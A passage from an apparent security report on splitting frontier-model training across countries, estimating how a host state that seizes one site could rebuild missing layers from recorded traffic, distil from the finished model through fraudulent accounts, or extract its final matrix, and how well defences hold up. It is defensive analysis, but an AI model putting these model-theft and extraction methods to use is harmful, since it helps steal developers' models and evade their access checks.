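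Some designs are meant to make one site's experts useful without the others. *FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model for organisations that want to train together but can't share their data. Each organisation trains its own expert on a closed dataset. The model combines these experts with a general expert trained on public data, using routing based on each expert's domain and no joint training. The combined model showed an average relative improvement of 41% over the general expert.

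A project could give each country one domain in this way and avoid nearly all traffic between sites during training. A host that seized its site would then have the public expert and the local specialist, which together already work as a model for that domain, so the completion cost there would be close to zero. For the other domains, the host would have only what the public expert had learned.

The gain might still be modest if the expert had learned from data already in the country, such as national health records, since the host could train a similar one itself. The project could drop the seized expert and keep using the rest, because FlexOlmo lets users exclude any expert without retraining. Neither side could drop a missing stage and use the rest. But FlexOlmo's experts are at the scale of a 7-billion-weight model, and it isn't clear that a frontier model could be assembled from parts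 that never trained together.

*DiPaCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier design from Google DeepMind, divides a model into 256 paths. Each path is a complete small model with 150 million weights, assembled from modules that it shares with other paths. Workers train different paths and occasionally synchronize the shared modules using DiLoCo. Each input needs only one path. The system outperformed an ordinary model with 1 billion weights after the same number of training steps.

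Any site in such a system holds working models, and because paths share modules, it could obtain much more than its assigned part. Suppose a path consists of two modules, each chosen from 16 alternatives, so that there are 256 possible paths and each module appears in 16 of them. A site with a random fifth of the paths would have only about a 2.5% chance of lacking a given module, so it would hold nearly all of them and could assemble most of the paths assigned to other countries. To prevent this, the project would have to give each country paths that overlap as little as possible with other countries' paths, and the modules would then learn less from one another's data.

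## Training substitutes from recorded traffic between sites

A host state that expects a crisis may start copying the traffic on a site's links weeks before it seizes the building. In a model split into stages, this traffic consists of activations and gradients. Because these show what the layers at other sites do, the host could use them to train substitutes for those layers, even without any of the original weights. That might take far less compute than training new layers on text alone, particularly if the host has both the inputs and the outputs of the missing layers.

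### What each site can see

The third site of the illustrative run, which holds layers 41 to 60, handles four streams of traffic. It receives activations from layer 40 and sends its own to layer 61. It also receives gradients from layer 61 and sends its own to layer 40. Each stream carries about 57 kilobytes per token. If the host kept the site's weights from the same time as the traffic, it only has to record the two incoming streams, because it can recompute the outgoing ones.

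For layers 1 to 40, this host sees the output but not the input, which is text that a middle site never receives. For layers 61 to 100, it sees the input but not the predictions, which are produced in another country. All it gets back from those layers is gradients, which show how small changes in the activations would have changed the loss.

| Site | Missing layers before it | Missing layers after it |
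|---|---|---|
| First (1–20) | none | inputs and returning gradients |
| Middle (41–60) | outputs, and inputs only if the host has the text | inputs and returning gradients |
| Last (81–100) | inputs and outputs | none |

The last site reveals the most. To compute the loss, it needs the tokens the model should have predicted, which are the input text shifted by one position. Its host therefore has almost all of the input to layer 1 and all of the output of layer 80.

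The project could withhold the text by sending the last site's output to the first country and computing the loss there. *UnSplit* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2021) describes a similar arrangement for split learning, in which a client keeps all the data and trains both ends of the model while a server trains the middle. In a five-country run, however, this would let the first country see what went into the other four stages and what came out.

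Host states can also pool their recordings. The hosts of the second and fourth stages together have the inputs and outputs of the third stage, without needing any text.

### Learning from both ends

When a host has both the inputs and the outputs of a missing part, it can use module-wise regression. A substitute receives the recorded inputs, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the difference between its outputs and the recorded ones:

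error = ‖recorded output − substitute's output‖² / ‖recorded output‖²

An error of 0 means a perfect match, and a substitute that always output zeros would have an error of 1. The rest of the model does not have to run during this training, so each token requires only the compute needed to train the substitute.

The best evidence on the cost of training substitutes comes from engineers who make finished models cheaper to run. *Puzzle* (Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues, 2024) describes NVIDIA's method, which trains smaller alternatives for each layer of a model and then selects a combination that fits a given chip. The method trains each alternative separately on the original layer's inputs and outputs, so the alternative gets correct inputs from the start and has only a fairly simple function to learn.

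About 1 billion tokens were enough for this step, and the second 500 million added little. NVIDIA then trained the whole assembled model to imitate the original, because layers trained separately do not learn to correct one another's errors. The table shows this result and two from later versions of the method.

| New model | Original | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-51B | Llama 3.1 70B | 1 billion tokens for the separate parts, 45 billion for the whole | 98.4% of the original's accuracy |
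| Llama-Nemotron Ultra, 253 billion weights | Llama 3.1 405B | 65 billion tokens of imitation, 88 billion of ordinary text | 88.1 on the knowledge test MMLU, against 88.6 |
| Nemotron-H 47B | Nemotron-H 56B | about 1/300 of the tokens needed from scratch | accuracy on par |

NVIDIA needed about 0.3% as many tokens as the more than 15 trillion Meta used to train the 70-billion-weight original. Even before the joint training, Nemotron-51B scored 78.4 on MMLU, compared with 81.7 for the original. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) reports that the Ultra model beat its original on mathematics and programming tests. *Nemotron-H* (2025) describes a simpler version of the method that uses the same design for every layer.

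A host's recordings might be useful even if they covered a narrow range of text. Bercovich and colleagues repeated the separate training using only English books from Project Gutenberg, most of them literary. The resulting model scored 74.8 on MMLU, and on the science and mathematics questions it scored 92% as high as the standard version.

### What the host lacks

A host would probably face higher costs than these. NVIDIA's alternative layers started from the original layers' weights, and many layers of the new model stayed close to the originals. NVIDIA's search left layers 16 to 42 of the 80 at full computational capacity, which suggests that the middle of the model is hard to simplify. A host that lacks the middle stage would have to train replacements for 20 such layers from random weights.

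For comparison, Bercovich and colleagues trained the complete 70-billion-weight design from random weights on 10 billion tokens. It scored 23% on MMLU, about the same as random guessing. This shows how much the inherited weights contributed, but the experiment did not test regression on individual layers from a random start.

New parts can learn from random initial weights, at least when they are small. The attacker in the Apple experiments by Sakamoto and colleagues trained the MLPs of a 0.6-billion-weight model this way. *Llamba* (2025) describes replacing the attention in Llama models of up to 8 billion weights with a different mechanism, Mamba-2. Each new block first learned separately to match the original model's internal activations, and then the whole model learned to match the original's predictions.

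In all these cases, the engineers could observe the original model after every layer. A host can observe it only at the boundaries between stages, so it has to fit 20 or more layers at once. The errors can be larger and harder to trace to a particular layer.

The host also has no complete model to use as a teacher during the joint training. For Nemotron-51B, NVIDIA compared several training objectives over about 5 billion tokens, using scores that combine MMLU with a test of conversation.

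| Training objective | Combined score |
|---|---|
| No joint training | 82.6 |
| Predict ordinary text | 77.8 |
| Match the original's internal activations | 83.4 |
| Match its predictions | 83.1 |
| Match both | 84.2 |
| Original model | 85.5 |

Training on ordinary text made the model worse, almost entirely at conversation. This probably matters less to a host, which would be repairing a base model, whereas the original in this test had already been post-trained. The host could also use its recordings to match the original's activations at the boundaries, which worked slightly better than matching predictions.

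Substitutes trained separately can also work badly together. Xu and Yu (2026), in *When Does Blockwise Additivity Break?*, replaced two to six blocks at a time in two image models. In 79% of the combinations for one model and 90% for the other, the combined damage exceeded the sum of the damage from each replacement alone. The median excess was modest, at 9% and 16%. In the smaller model, replacements up to two layers apart affected each other far more than those farther apart.

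A host that trains one substitute for a whole stage avoids most of this problem, since the neighbouring layers inside it learn together. The problem remains where the substitute meets the seized layers, and further training does not always remove it. Xu and Yu compared two methods of choosing models. One added up the damage each replacement did on its own, and the other also measured how replacements affected each other. After 10,000 steps of further training, the first method's choices still trailed by 3 to 10 percentage points for the two image models. For a third model, of a different design, the gap shrank to under 2 points within 500 steps.

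### What regression would cost in the illustrative run

Let m be the share of the layers that the host has to replace and k the number of tokens it trains on, as a share of the original 20 trillion. The regression then adds

c = m × k

to the completion cost. The table also gives the time at the seized site.

| Part to replace | k = 1% | k = 5% | k = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 0.002 (1 day) | 0.01 (5 days) | 0.04 (18 days) |
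| Two stages | 0.004 (2 days) | 0.02 (9 days) | 0.08 (36 days) |
| Four stages | 0.008 (4 days) | 0.04 (18 days) | 0.16 (72 days) |

Joint training would then require the full compute per token, so training on 1% of the tokens would add 0.01 to the completion cost, or 4.5 days. These amounts are far below the 0.5 or more estimated for a host with one stage and no recordings. But nobody has published a measurement of k for a 20-layer stage that starts from random weights. NVIDIA's billion tokens would be 0.005% of the tokens in the illustrative run. Even if a stage needed a thousand times as many, a coalition that lacked only that stage could train the substitute with about 1% of the original compute.

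The last site's host has to replace four stages as one 80-layer block, which is close to rebuilding the whole model by imitation. Sakamoto and colleagues estimate that distilling a complete model from its outputs takes compute of the same order as pretraining. Recorded activations contain much more detail than predictions, so the host might need less, but 20% of the tokens would be an optimistic guess. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes using 1 trillion tokens to distill each of two models from larger teachers. Both models started from trained weights, and NVIDIA was trying to improve them, which would take more training than a repair.

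Recordings would reveal more if the project had split its model into slices or divided it by expert. A site with slices receives the completed sums after every attention and MLP step, so its host knows the input and output of every layer. If the model is divided by expert, the host sees what its site sends to each expert it lacks and what comes back, which is very close to the setup in the Apple experiments. Recording all the forward sums in the sliced illustrative model would take about 11.5 megabytes per token, 200 times as much as recording one stream between stages.

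### When only one end is visible

Research on split learning has tested how well an attacker who sees only one end of a model can rebuild the other party's layers. *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2023) tested an attacker that, like the host of the first stage, held the early layers and received gradients but no predictions. The target was VGG-11, an 11-layer image classifier with roughly 10 million weights in its usual form for small images. It sorted images into ten categories with 91.9% accuracy.

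The best attack produced a substitute with over 90% accuracy when the last five layers were missing. Without the original training images, the attacker still reached about 85%. The attacks failed badly when many more layers were missing.

One of the most effective attacks kept the early layers and trained new later ones on the attacker's part of the training data, without using the gradients. This suggests that a state hosting the first stage would benefit mainly from the layers and text held there, and much less from recording the links. Gradient matching, which trains the substitute to return the same gradients as the original, worked very well when the missing part was small, but much worse when it was larger.

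Li and colleagues give a mathematical reason for this. A single gradient reveals all the weights of a one-layer linear function with one output. With two layers and a simple nonlinear function between them, gradients leave the signs of some quantities unknown, and the attacker needs predictions to determine them.

In the illustrative run, the recorded traffic would quickly provide enough data. Each token's gradient at a boundary has 28,672 numbers, so 14 million tokens supply as many numbers as there are weights in 40 missing layers, and that many tokens pass the boundary in less than six seconds. The hard part is finding weights that would have produced those gradients.

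Erdoğan and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which the attacker holds the later layers and sees only the activations that arrive. The attacker knows the design of the earlier layers but has no data, so it has to guess the inputs and the weights together. The table gives the accuracy of the rebuilt models on three sets of small images, where random guessing would score 10%.

| Hidden layers | Handwritten digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 photographs |
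|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98% | 88% | 71% |
| 1 | 97% | 86% | 58% |
| 3 | 94% | 81% | 55% |
| 6 | 63% | 16% | 19% |

A training method meant to make activations reveal less about the inputs did not prevent this theft. With three hidden layers, the rebuilt models were about as accurate as the originals. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) lists another attack, in which the server trains an imitation of the client's layers without knowing their structure.

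These experiments are very far from frontier scale. The host of a middle stage lacks 40 layers on each side, and each group of 40 has 400 billion weights, about 40,000 times as many as all of VGG-11. The attacks were already failing on two of the three image sets when six layers were hidden. The experiments with hidden early layers show that depth makes reconstruction harder, but they ran on a personal computer, using sets of ten images. A government with thousands of chips and billions of recorded tokens could try much more.

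### How much the host would have to store

One stream of activations for all 20 trillion tokens would fill about 1.15 exabytes, or roughly 38,000 hard disks of 30 TB each. A host could try module-wise regression with far less data.

| Tokens recorded | Time at full traffic | Training steps | Storage per stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 6.5 minutes | 19 | 57 TB |
| 45 billion | 5 hours | 875 | 2.6 petabytes |
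| 200 billion (1%) | 22 hours | 3,900 | 11.5 petabytes |
| 1 trillion (5%) | 4.5 days | 19,400 | 57 petabytes |
| 20 trillion | 90 days | 389,000 | 1.15 exabytes |

The traffic from 1% of the run would fit on about 380 disks of 30 TB each, which a state could easily afford. If the project compressed its traffic to save bandwidth, the recordings would shrink by the same factor. A host with spare chips could also train substitutes on the live traffic and store almost nothing. But keeping up with every token would take as many chips as the missing stages use, so the host would have to train on a sample of the traffic.

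### Changing weights

Puzzle and its successors work with a finished model with fixed weights, whereas a model in training changes at every step. Li and colleagues found that the gradients for the same image differed drastically from one pass through the training data to the next when the network was learning from scratch, but were consistent when it was only being fine-tuned.

The host could avoid most of this problem by recording for only a few minutes, because the weights change little over 19 steps. A recording of several days would mix examples from thousands of slightly different models, and nobody has measured how much that would hurt the substitute at this scale. The best time to record would be the last days of pretraining, when the learning rate is low and the weights are close to their final values.

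The host can still use an older recording if it also has the weights of its own stage from the same time, perhaps from the site's archive. The substitutes will then fit the old version of the stage, and the host loses only the training done since the recording.

### Encrypted links and boundary transforms

Encryption makes a copy taken from the cable unreadable. Modern protocols also use temporary keys and delete them afterwards, so seizing the site later would not unlock old recordings. But the site has to decrypt the traffic before its chips can use it, so a host with cooperative staff could copy the decrypted traffic inside the building.

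Boundary transforms change how the activations are encoded, so recordings from before and after a change do not match. If the illustrative run changed the encoding every 100 steps, as Long and colleagues did in training, each interval would last 33 minutes and contain about 5 billion tokens, already five times as many as NVIDIA used for its separate parts. The transforms also travel over the same links, so a host that records everything its site sends and receives would have the matrices needed to convert all its recordings to a single encoding.

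The risk can be greater after pretraining if the project keeps running the finished model across the same five sites, whether to test it or to serve users. The weights are then fixed, so recordings made weeks apart all come from the same model. This traffic contains no gradients, but regression does not need them. Running the model only in one trusted country would avoid this risk.

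## Adding answers from the finished model to the seized weights

If the project kept a copy of the lost stage in another country, it can finish the illustrative model at the other four sites and will probably want to sell access to it. The host state, which holds a fifth of an older version, can then put questions to the finished model, under false names if necessary. Unlike recording traffic, this doesn't require a cable on the host's territory.

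### Learning from answers alone

Output distillation trains one model (the student) to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher). In its most informative form, the student sees the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token, and training minimises

loss = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

Here p(x) is the teacher's probability for token x, q(x) is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose the teacher gives "rain" 60% and "snow" 30% as the next word of a weather forecast. A student that sees the probabilities learns both figures at once. A service that returns only text shows "rain" in six answers out of ten, so the student needs many answers to learn the same probabilities. Attackers therefore usually collect questions and answers in bulk and train on the answers as ordinary text.

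Training on the finished model's answers copies its behaviour but not its weights. It requires a separate student network, which learns only the behaviour that the questions bring out. Sakamoto and colleagues estimate that training a student from scratch this way takes about as much compute as pretraining, but a developer with a pretrained base model can use the answers for post-training, where a small amount of good data has a large effect.

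*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) compared small models trained on the same mathematics questions by distillation (training on another model's answers), by reinforcement learning, or by distillation followed by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in almost every case, and the combination beat both. Distillation increased the share of problems that a model could solve at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning then taught it to solve them reliably. A host that has the finished model's answers can therefore skip part of the post-training, but it still needs chips for the rest, and the seized site can supply them.

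### The campaigns of 2026

Companies have accused one another of doing this on a large scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of nearly 700 per account.

| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets |
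|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, tool use |

Some of the alleged methods go beyond copying answers. DeepSeek's prompts had Claude grade responses against a list of criteria, which would provide the scores for reinforcement learning. Other prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. A host state could use a foreign model as a grader in the same way, whatever weights it held.

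Other American developers have made similar complaints. Lawfare mentions that Google reported a case involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, and Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) includes OpenAI among the accusers. In September, WDEZ reported that Anthropic had disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories and linked the largest to Alibaba.

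The same month, three US security agencies issued a joint advisory. According to MeriTalk, the advisory names six Chinese companies and says they have extracted billions of tokens across millions of interactions since at least late 2024. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

These are accusations by competitors and by a government in a trade dispute. PC Gamer reports that the Chinese embassy called the White House's version "pure slander". Anthropic also has a policy interest, since it supports export controls on chips and argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for them. But it gives fairly specific grounds for its attributions, including network addresses, account data that matched named researchers, and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies.

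How much the copying achieved is much less clear. According to Axios, the White House thinks the copies appear to match American models at a fraction of the cost. But Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, argued that their abilities may not hold up over time. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign before the resulting model came out, but published no test comparing versions of that model trained with and without Claude's answers. The accused companies also have large training efforts of their own, so the quality of their models is weak evidence of what distillation contributed.

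The quantities suggest a supplement to pretraining. If an exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, all three campaigns in Anthropic's February account would come to about 33 billion tokens, or 0.17% of the text in the illustrative run. That is a lot of post-training data and almost nothing by the standards of pretraining. (The agencies' word "core" could still be right, if those tokens taught skills that the companies could not have produced themselves.)

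### Relearning hidden layers from answers

Unlike these companies, a host state also holds some of the original model's weights. The closest experiment comes from research on selling models to hospitals and other customers that can't send their data to an outside service. The vendor installs the model in the customer's building but locks a few layers inside secure hardware, so the customer can adapt the rest but can't copy the whole model.

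Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, tested which layers the vendor should lock away. They used five open models with 1.3 to 70 billion weights and played the thief themselves. The attacker knows the design of the hidden layers but not their weights, and proceeds in three steps:

1. It sends the model questions and collects the answers.
2. It fills the gap with new layers of the same design and random weights.
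3. It trains the patched model to give the collected answers.

One version of the attack trained all the layers, and a second trained only the new ones. A third trained the new layers separately to reproduce the hidden layers' outputs, which the attacker can observe where they leave the secure hardware. The basic training set had 51,000 examples, half from a collection of exam questions and half from general instructions.

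The team measured success by the distillation ratio, which is the copy's score on a test divided by the original's, and averaged it over 16 tests. The table shows the results when training changed all the layers.

| Model | Last layer hidden | First one or two layers hidden | All layers hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 77.9% | 21.9% | 22.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 86.5% | 25.3% | 25.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 73.7% | 22.5% | 22.8% |
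| Phi-2 | 88.9% | 23.9% | 22.4% |

The individual scores for Llama 2 70B show that the attacker had recovered essentially nothing. The ratio was still 22% because guessing earns points on multiple-choice tests, so it does not mean that the copy kept a fifth of the original's abilities. Here two layers are missing from one end or the other of the model.

| Test | Original | Last two hidden | First two hidden | All hidden |
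|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge, four choices) | 63.1 | 63.6 | 23.2 | 23.0 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 73.5 | 52.7 | 0 | 0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 25.0 | 13.4 | 0 | 0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 53.2 | 27.8 | 0 | 0 |

Hiding the model's last layers failed to protect it because the attacker still had nearly all of the computation. The activations that reached the missing layers were correct, so the new layers only had to learn the last step towards an answer. Even so, the copy lost about half of the original's mathematical ability, so the last layers did more than choose the wording.

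When the first layers are missing, every later layer receives wrong input. Huang and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for why the damage grows, using an idealised network with infinitely many layers, each containing attention but no MLP. Each layer doubles what the lists for different tokens have in common and multiplies their differences by some factor below two. If an early layer is wrong, enough layers follow for the common part to grow far larger than the differences, so the network can no longer distinguish the tokens, whereas too few layers follow a wrong late layer for this to happen.

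Real models have MLPs and a limited number of layers, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof. They show a transition point, but its position varies between models. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, hiding a single layer gave good protection if the layer came before about the 14th. In Mistral 7B, which also has 32, the change came around the 24th. In the two Phi models, only the first pair of layers gave this protection. In a model with 350 million weights, the best layers to hide were in the middle.

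Within the range tested, more answers barely helped the attacker when the first layer of Llama 2 7B was hidden. Going from 51,000 to 500,000 examples raised the average ratio from 25.3% to 25.8%. With the last layer hidden instead, the same increase raised the ratio from 86.5% to 96.9%.

But even the largest set was tiny compared with what a state could collect. Each example had at most 512 tokens, so 500,000 examples contain at most 256 million tokens, which the illustrative run processes in under two minutes. The learning rate was also suited to light fine-tuning, and Long and colleagues' results suggest that such a rate is too low for a badly broken model. The separate training of the new layers used a higher rate and went through the data 30 times, but it did no better on the 70-billion-weight model. Still, 51,000 examples cover few of the inputs a language model can receive. The results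 show that early layers are hard to relearn on a budget much smaller than a government would have.

### Earlier attempts to hide part of a model

*No Privacy Left Outside* (2023), an older study by Zhang, Gong and colleagues, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about hiding a few layers. It reviewed methods of protecting models on phones and similar devices, where engineers had shielded only part of each model because secure hardware is so slow. The team tested one example of each of five approaches: shielding the last layer, the first four layers, a random fifth of the layers, the largest 1% of the weights, or the simple nonlinear steps with the remaining weights disguised.

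The attacker could request labels for fewer inputs than 1% of the training set's size. When the whole model was exposed, the attacker's stolen copies were 4.24 times as accurate as when the whole model was shielded. With the partial shields, they were still 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate, so those shields removed only 10 to 15% of the advantage of seeing the weights.

This attacker's results differ from Huang and colleagues' partly because the attacker had a good substitute for the missing part. Developers had made the protected models by adapting public ones, so the attacker could use the public version's layers in place of the missing ones instead of random numbers. The host of a frontier model has no such public version, though an old checkpoint of another stage in the site's archive could serve the same purpose.

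Zhang and colleagues attributed the weakness to dividing the model after training it. By then, what the model has learned is spread through all its weights, and no small part contains all of it. Their design starts with a public model, adds small private pieces and trains only those, so the secure hardware can hold everything worth protecting. It matched the security of shielding the whole model, with less than a tenth of the computing overhead of earlier methods.

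A multi-country project could use the same idea for post-training. It could pretrain across five countries, then put the skills it most wants to protect into small added parts that never leave a country it trusts. A host state that seized a site elsewhere would get none of those parts. The tests used networks small enough to run on a phone, so they don't show whether small added parts could hold the results of a long reinforcement learning run.

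In some cases an attacker needs no weights at all to recover a piece of the original. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, extracted the last matrix of commercial models through their public interfaces. This matrix, W, turns the final list of activations, g, into one score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = W × g

The list of scores may have 100,000 entries, but g has only as many numbers as the model's width. The list for any prompt is therefore a combination of that many basic patterns. Once the attacker has collected more lists than the model's width, they can use standard linear algebra to recover the width and the matrix W, except for an unknown change of code that mixes W's columns.

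The interfaces of the time did not show full lists of scores, but OpenAI's showed the probabilities of the top few tokens and let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. The team could combine these two features to work out the remaining scores. For less than $20, it obtained the complete last matrices of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage. It also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that extracting that model's matrix would cost under $2,000. After the team warned the providers, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

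For the illustrative model, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the matrix would have about 2.9 billion weights, or 0.3% of the total. More usefully, a host with the matrix and full lists of scores could calculate the last layer's output for every token, in an unknown but fixed code. It could then train against 28,672 numbers per token instead of one word, much like a host that records the traffic at a boundary. Providers closed this route in 2024, so a host should expect to receive mostly text.

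### Which stage the host holds

Taken at face value, the results of Huang and colleagues mean that the position of the missing layers can matter more than their number. An attacker who lacked one layer of Llama 2 7B could largely replace it if it came at the end of the model, but not if it came at the beginning. In the illustrative run, a coalition of host states would therefore have a much better chance of replacing the missing layers if it lacked only the last stage than if it lacked only the first.

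The difference in compute comes almost entirely from the number of tokens needed. Suppose a coalition holds four stages, keeps them frozen and trains the fifth. If the last stage is missing, each token takes 47% of the compute it took in the full training run. With 1% of the original tokens, the coalition would need about 0.5% of the original training compute, which the four seized sites could supply in 13 hours. If the first stage is missing, each token takes 73%. Even if the coalition then needed 20% of the original tokens, it would use about 15% of the original compute and finish in 16 or 17 days. Lacking the first stage would therefore delay such a coalition but probably not stop it. Both token percentages are guesses, and a project that had lost four of its five sites would have to finish the model at its remaining site before anyone could query it.

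The transition point is hard to carry over to a different model. If it lay at the same relative depth as in Llama 2 7B, the first two stages would be hard to relearn from answers. With Mistral's proportions, the first three would be, and with those of the Phi models, perhaps only the first. Only the first stage comes out as hard to replace with the proportions of all four models, so a project has some reason to put it in the country it trusts most. The project has a separate reason to put the last stage there, because that stage's site handles the most revealing traffic. But a country with both stages would hold two fifths of the layers.

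Huang and colleagues also found a quick way to rank layers by replacing a set of them with random ones and measuring the loss before any training. The higher this loss, the less an attacker later recovered, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.98 in four models (though only −0.33 in the 350-million-weight one). A project could try this on each of its five stages in an afternoon, but the measure may not distinguish the stages well, since a model with 20 random layers in a row is likely to produce nonsense wherever they are.

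These results are weak evidence about a host with a single stage, because it lacks 80 layers and most of these attackers lacked only one or two. One test comes close to the host's case, a comparison scheme in which the attacker held the first six of Llama 2 70B's 80 layers and had to relearn the other 74. The attacker's copy reached an average ratio of 21.8%, about the same as with no weights. The scheme also added noise to the model's answers, which may have lowered the ratio slightly.

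That result doesn't show that the six layers were worthless to the host of the first stage. Every failed attack did no better than guessing, and a test with that outcome can't distinguish an attacker who has saved a third of the work from one who has saved nothing. A longer experiment would have to train both attackers' models until they worked and compare the compute used. Until someone runs it, the best available estimate is still the one for a host without access to the finished model, a completion cost between 0.5 and 1. Answers from the finished model might lower that somewhat by providing better training text than the open web.

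The seized stage also comes from an earlier version of the model than the answers do, because the project completed pretraining and post-training after the seizure. In the experiments, the exposed layers and the answers came from the same finished model. Training all the layers together could correct this mismatch, but it would require the full compute per token. Freezing the old layers would leave the new model with an outdated part.

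A state with one stage and many answers can more simply train an open-weight model on those answers. Such a model has all its layers and already works, so every answer goes towards improving it. Access to the finished model therefore gives a host with one stage another reason to set the seized weights aside, although it helps a host with most of the layers complete the original.

### Account checks and their limits

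The owners would first respond to a seizure by blocking the host state's customers, but experience suggests that this stops only honest users. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and the accused laboratories allegedly reached it through resellers that spread requests over many accounts. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed the laboratories' requests with ordinary customers' requests, and replaced accounts as Anthropic closed them.

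Checks on identity and payment limit how many answers a host can collect. At 2,000 tokens per exchange, it would need 500 million exchanges to collect a trillion tokens, about 30 times as many as in the three campaigns combined. With as many exchanges per account as in those campaigns, it would need over 700,000 accounts. So a host can probably collect enough answers for post-training in secret, but it would have great difficulty collecting enough to replace pretraining.

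Looking for patterns across accounts is more promising than judging single requests. A single question about a proof could come from a student or a copying campaign, but tens of thousands of similar questions from coordinated accounts look suspicious. Anthropic has built tools to detect these patterns and shares technical clues with other companies. Javaheri and colleagues also favour this approach, but conclude from the public reports that existing systems probably recognise a campaign only after the attacker has the answers.

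### Defences inside the answers

Providers also try to make each answer less useful for training. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing, at length, before they reply, and the large American providers show only a summary of that text. Another method, antidistillation sampling, changes the choice of words and is meant to spoil the training of a model that learns from the answers, while keeping them readable.

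Both defences look much better right after distillation than they do later. Javaheri and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling with a student of 0.5 billion weights and a teacher of 1.5 billion. The three strengths they tried cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. Students trained on the altered answers did worse at first. After reinforcement learning, those from the two milder settings performed almost as well as a student trained on clean answers, and better than one that had received no answers. Only the strongest setting, which also ruined the teacher, did the students lasting harm. Even a 10% loss of accuracy would probably be too much for a commercial service.

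Hiding a model's reasoning gave no better protection. The team trained small students on answers and summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. For the Claude and GPT models, it could compare these students with others trained on the full hidden reasoning. After reinforcement learning, the two groups performed about equally well. Apparently, the answers and summaries show a student roughly how to approach a problem, and it learns the rest during reinforcement learning.

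These students had at most 3 billion weights and learned only mathematics, where a program can check the result. The defences may work better in fields without such checks, because reinforcement learning is harder there. But a host that has seized a site could do the extra training, so a project should not count on either defence.

Having the model refuse questions on a whole subject works better. Anthropic blocks its Claude Fable 5 model from answering many cybersecurity questions, and Javaheri and colleagues cite the company's report that this stopped a rival's attempt to copy the model's hacking skills. A project could do the same for the skills it least wants the host to have, if it can do without customers in those fields.

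### Withdrawing or changing the model

After a seizure, the owners could withdraw the model from sale or offer it only to customers they have vetted. The host would keep the answers it had already collected but could get almost no new ones. The owners would lose the income and influence that were part of their reason for building the model, possibly for as long as the host keeps training.

Changing the model would offer limited protection, because text from the new version would be just as useful for training, or more useful if the new version is better. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, the operators redirected nearly half of their traffic to it within 24 hours.

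## Optimizer state, training data, code and staff

A seized site may also have the optimizer's statistics, some of the training text, the project's software and some of its employees. The software could save the host months of work, even though it would fit on a memory stick. The optimizer's statistics take up more disk space than the weights but save about a day.

### What Adam stores

At each step, Adam works out the gradient g of every weight w and updates three numbers:

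m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Here η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The averages m and v start at zero and are too small at first, so Adam corrects them: m̂ = m / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v / (1 − β₂ᵗ), where t is the number of steps since the start.

The optimizer stores two statistics for every weight, so its state is twice as large as the weights at the same precision. *Memory-Efficient LLM Pretraining via Minimalist Optimizer Design* (2025) gives 13.5 GB for the weights of a 7-billion-weight model and 27 GB for Adam's statistics. In the illustrative run, the statistics make up 8 TB of the 12 TB of training state.

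The optimizer's running averages, m and v, describe only recent gradients. Developers of large models commonly set β₁ to 0.9 and β₂ to 0.95, so an old gradient loses half its influence on m in about 7 steps and on v in about 14. After 100 steps, less than 1% of the original value remains in either average. The seized site, working alone, would take under three hours to run 100 steps.

If the host restarts with m and v at zero, the danger is in the first few steps. On the first step, the correction makes m̂ equal to g and √v̂ equal to the size of g, so every weight moves by the full learning rate. In normal training, positive and negative gradients largely cancel in m, and a weight whose gradients are pure noise typically moves by only about 0.23 of the learning rate. For such a weight, the first step after a reset would be more than four times as large as usual. Engineers avoid this by starting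 with a very low learning rate and raising it gradually, which they call warm-up.

### Resuming with the weights alone

Engineers often resume training without the optimizer state, because publishers of open models rarely include it. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) describes this as a common workflow. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) reports a direct test, in which the team continued training a model with 405 million weights on 40 billion tokens of new text, once with the old optimizer state and once without it. The loss curves differed slightly at first, but by the end the gap was no larger than chance would explain.

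A much larger example is the 375-billion-weight flagship model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the Institute of Foundation Models at a university in Abu Dhabi. After 210,000 steps, the institute changed the mix of training text, discarded the optimizer state and warmed the learning rate up again over 1,000 steps. The loss averaged 0.88 just before the change and 1.10 over the first 100 steps after it.

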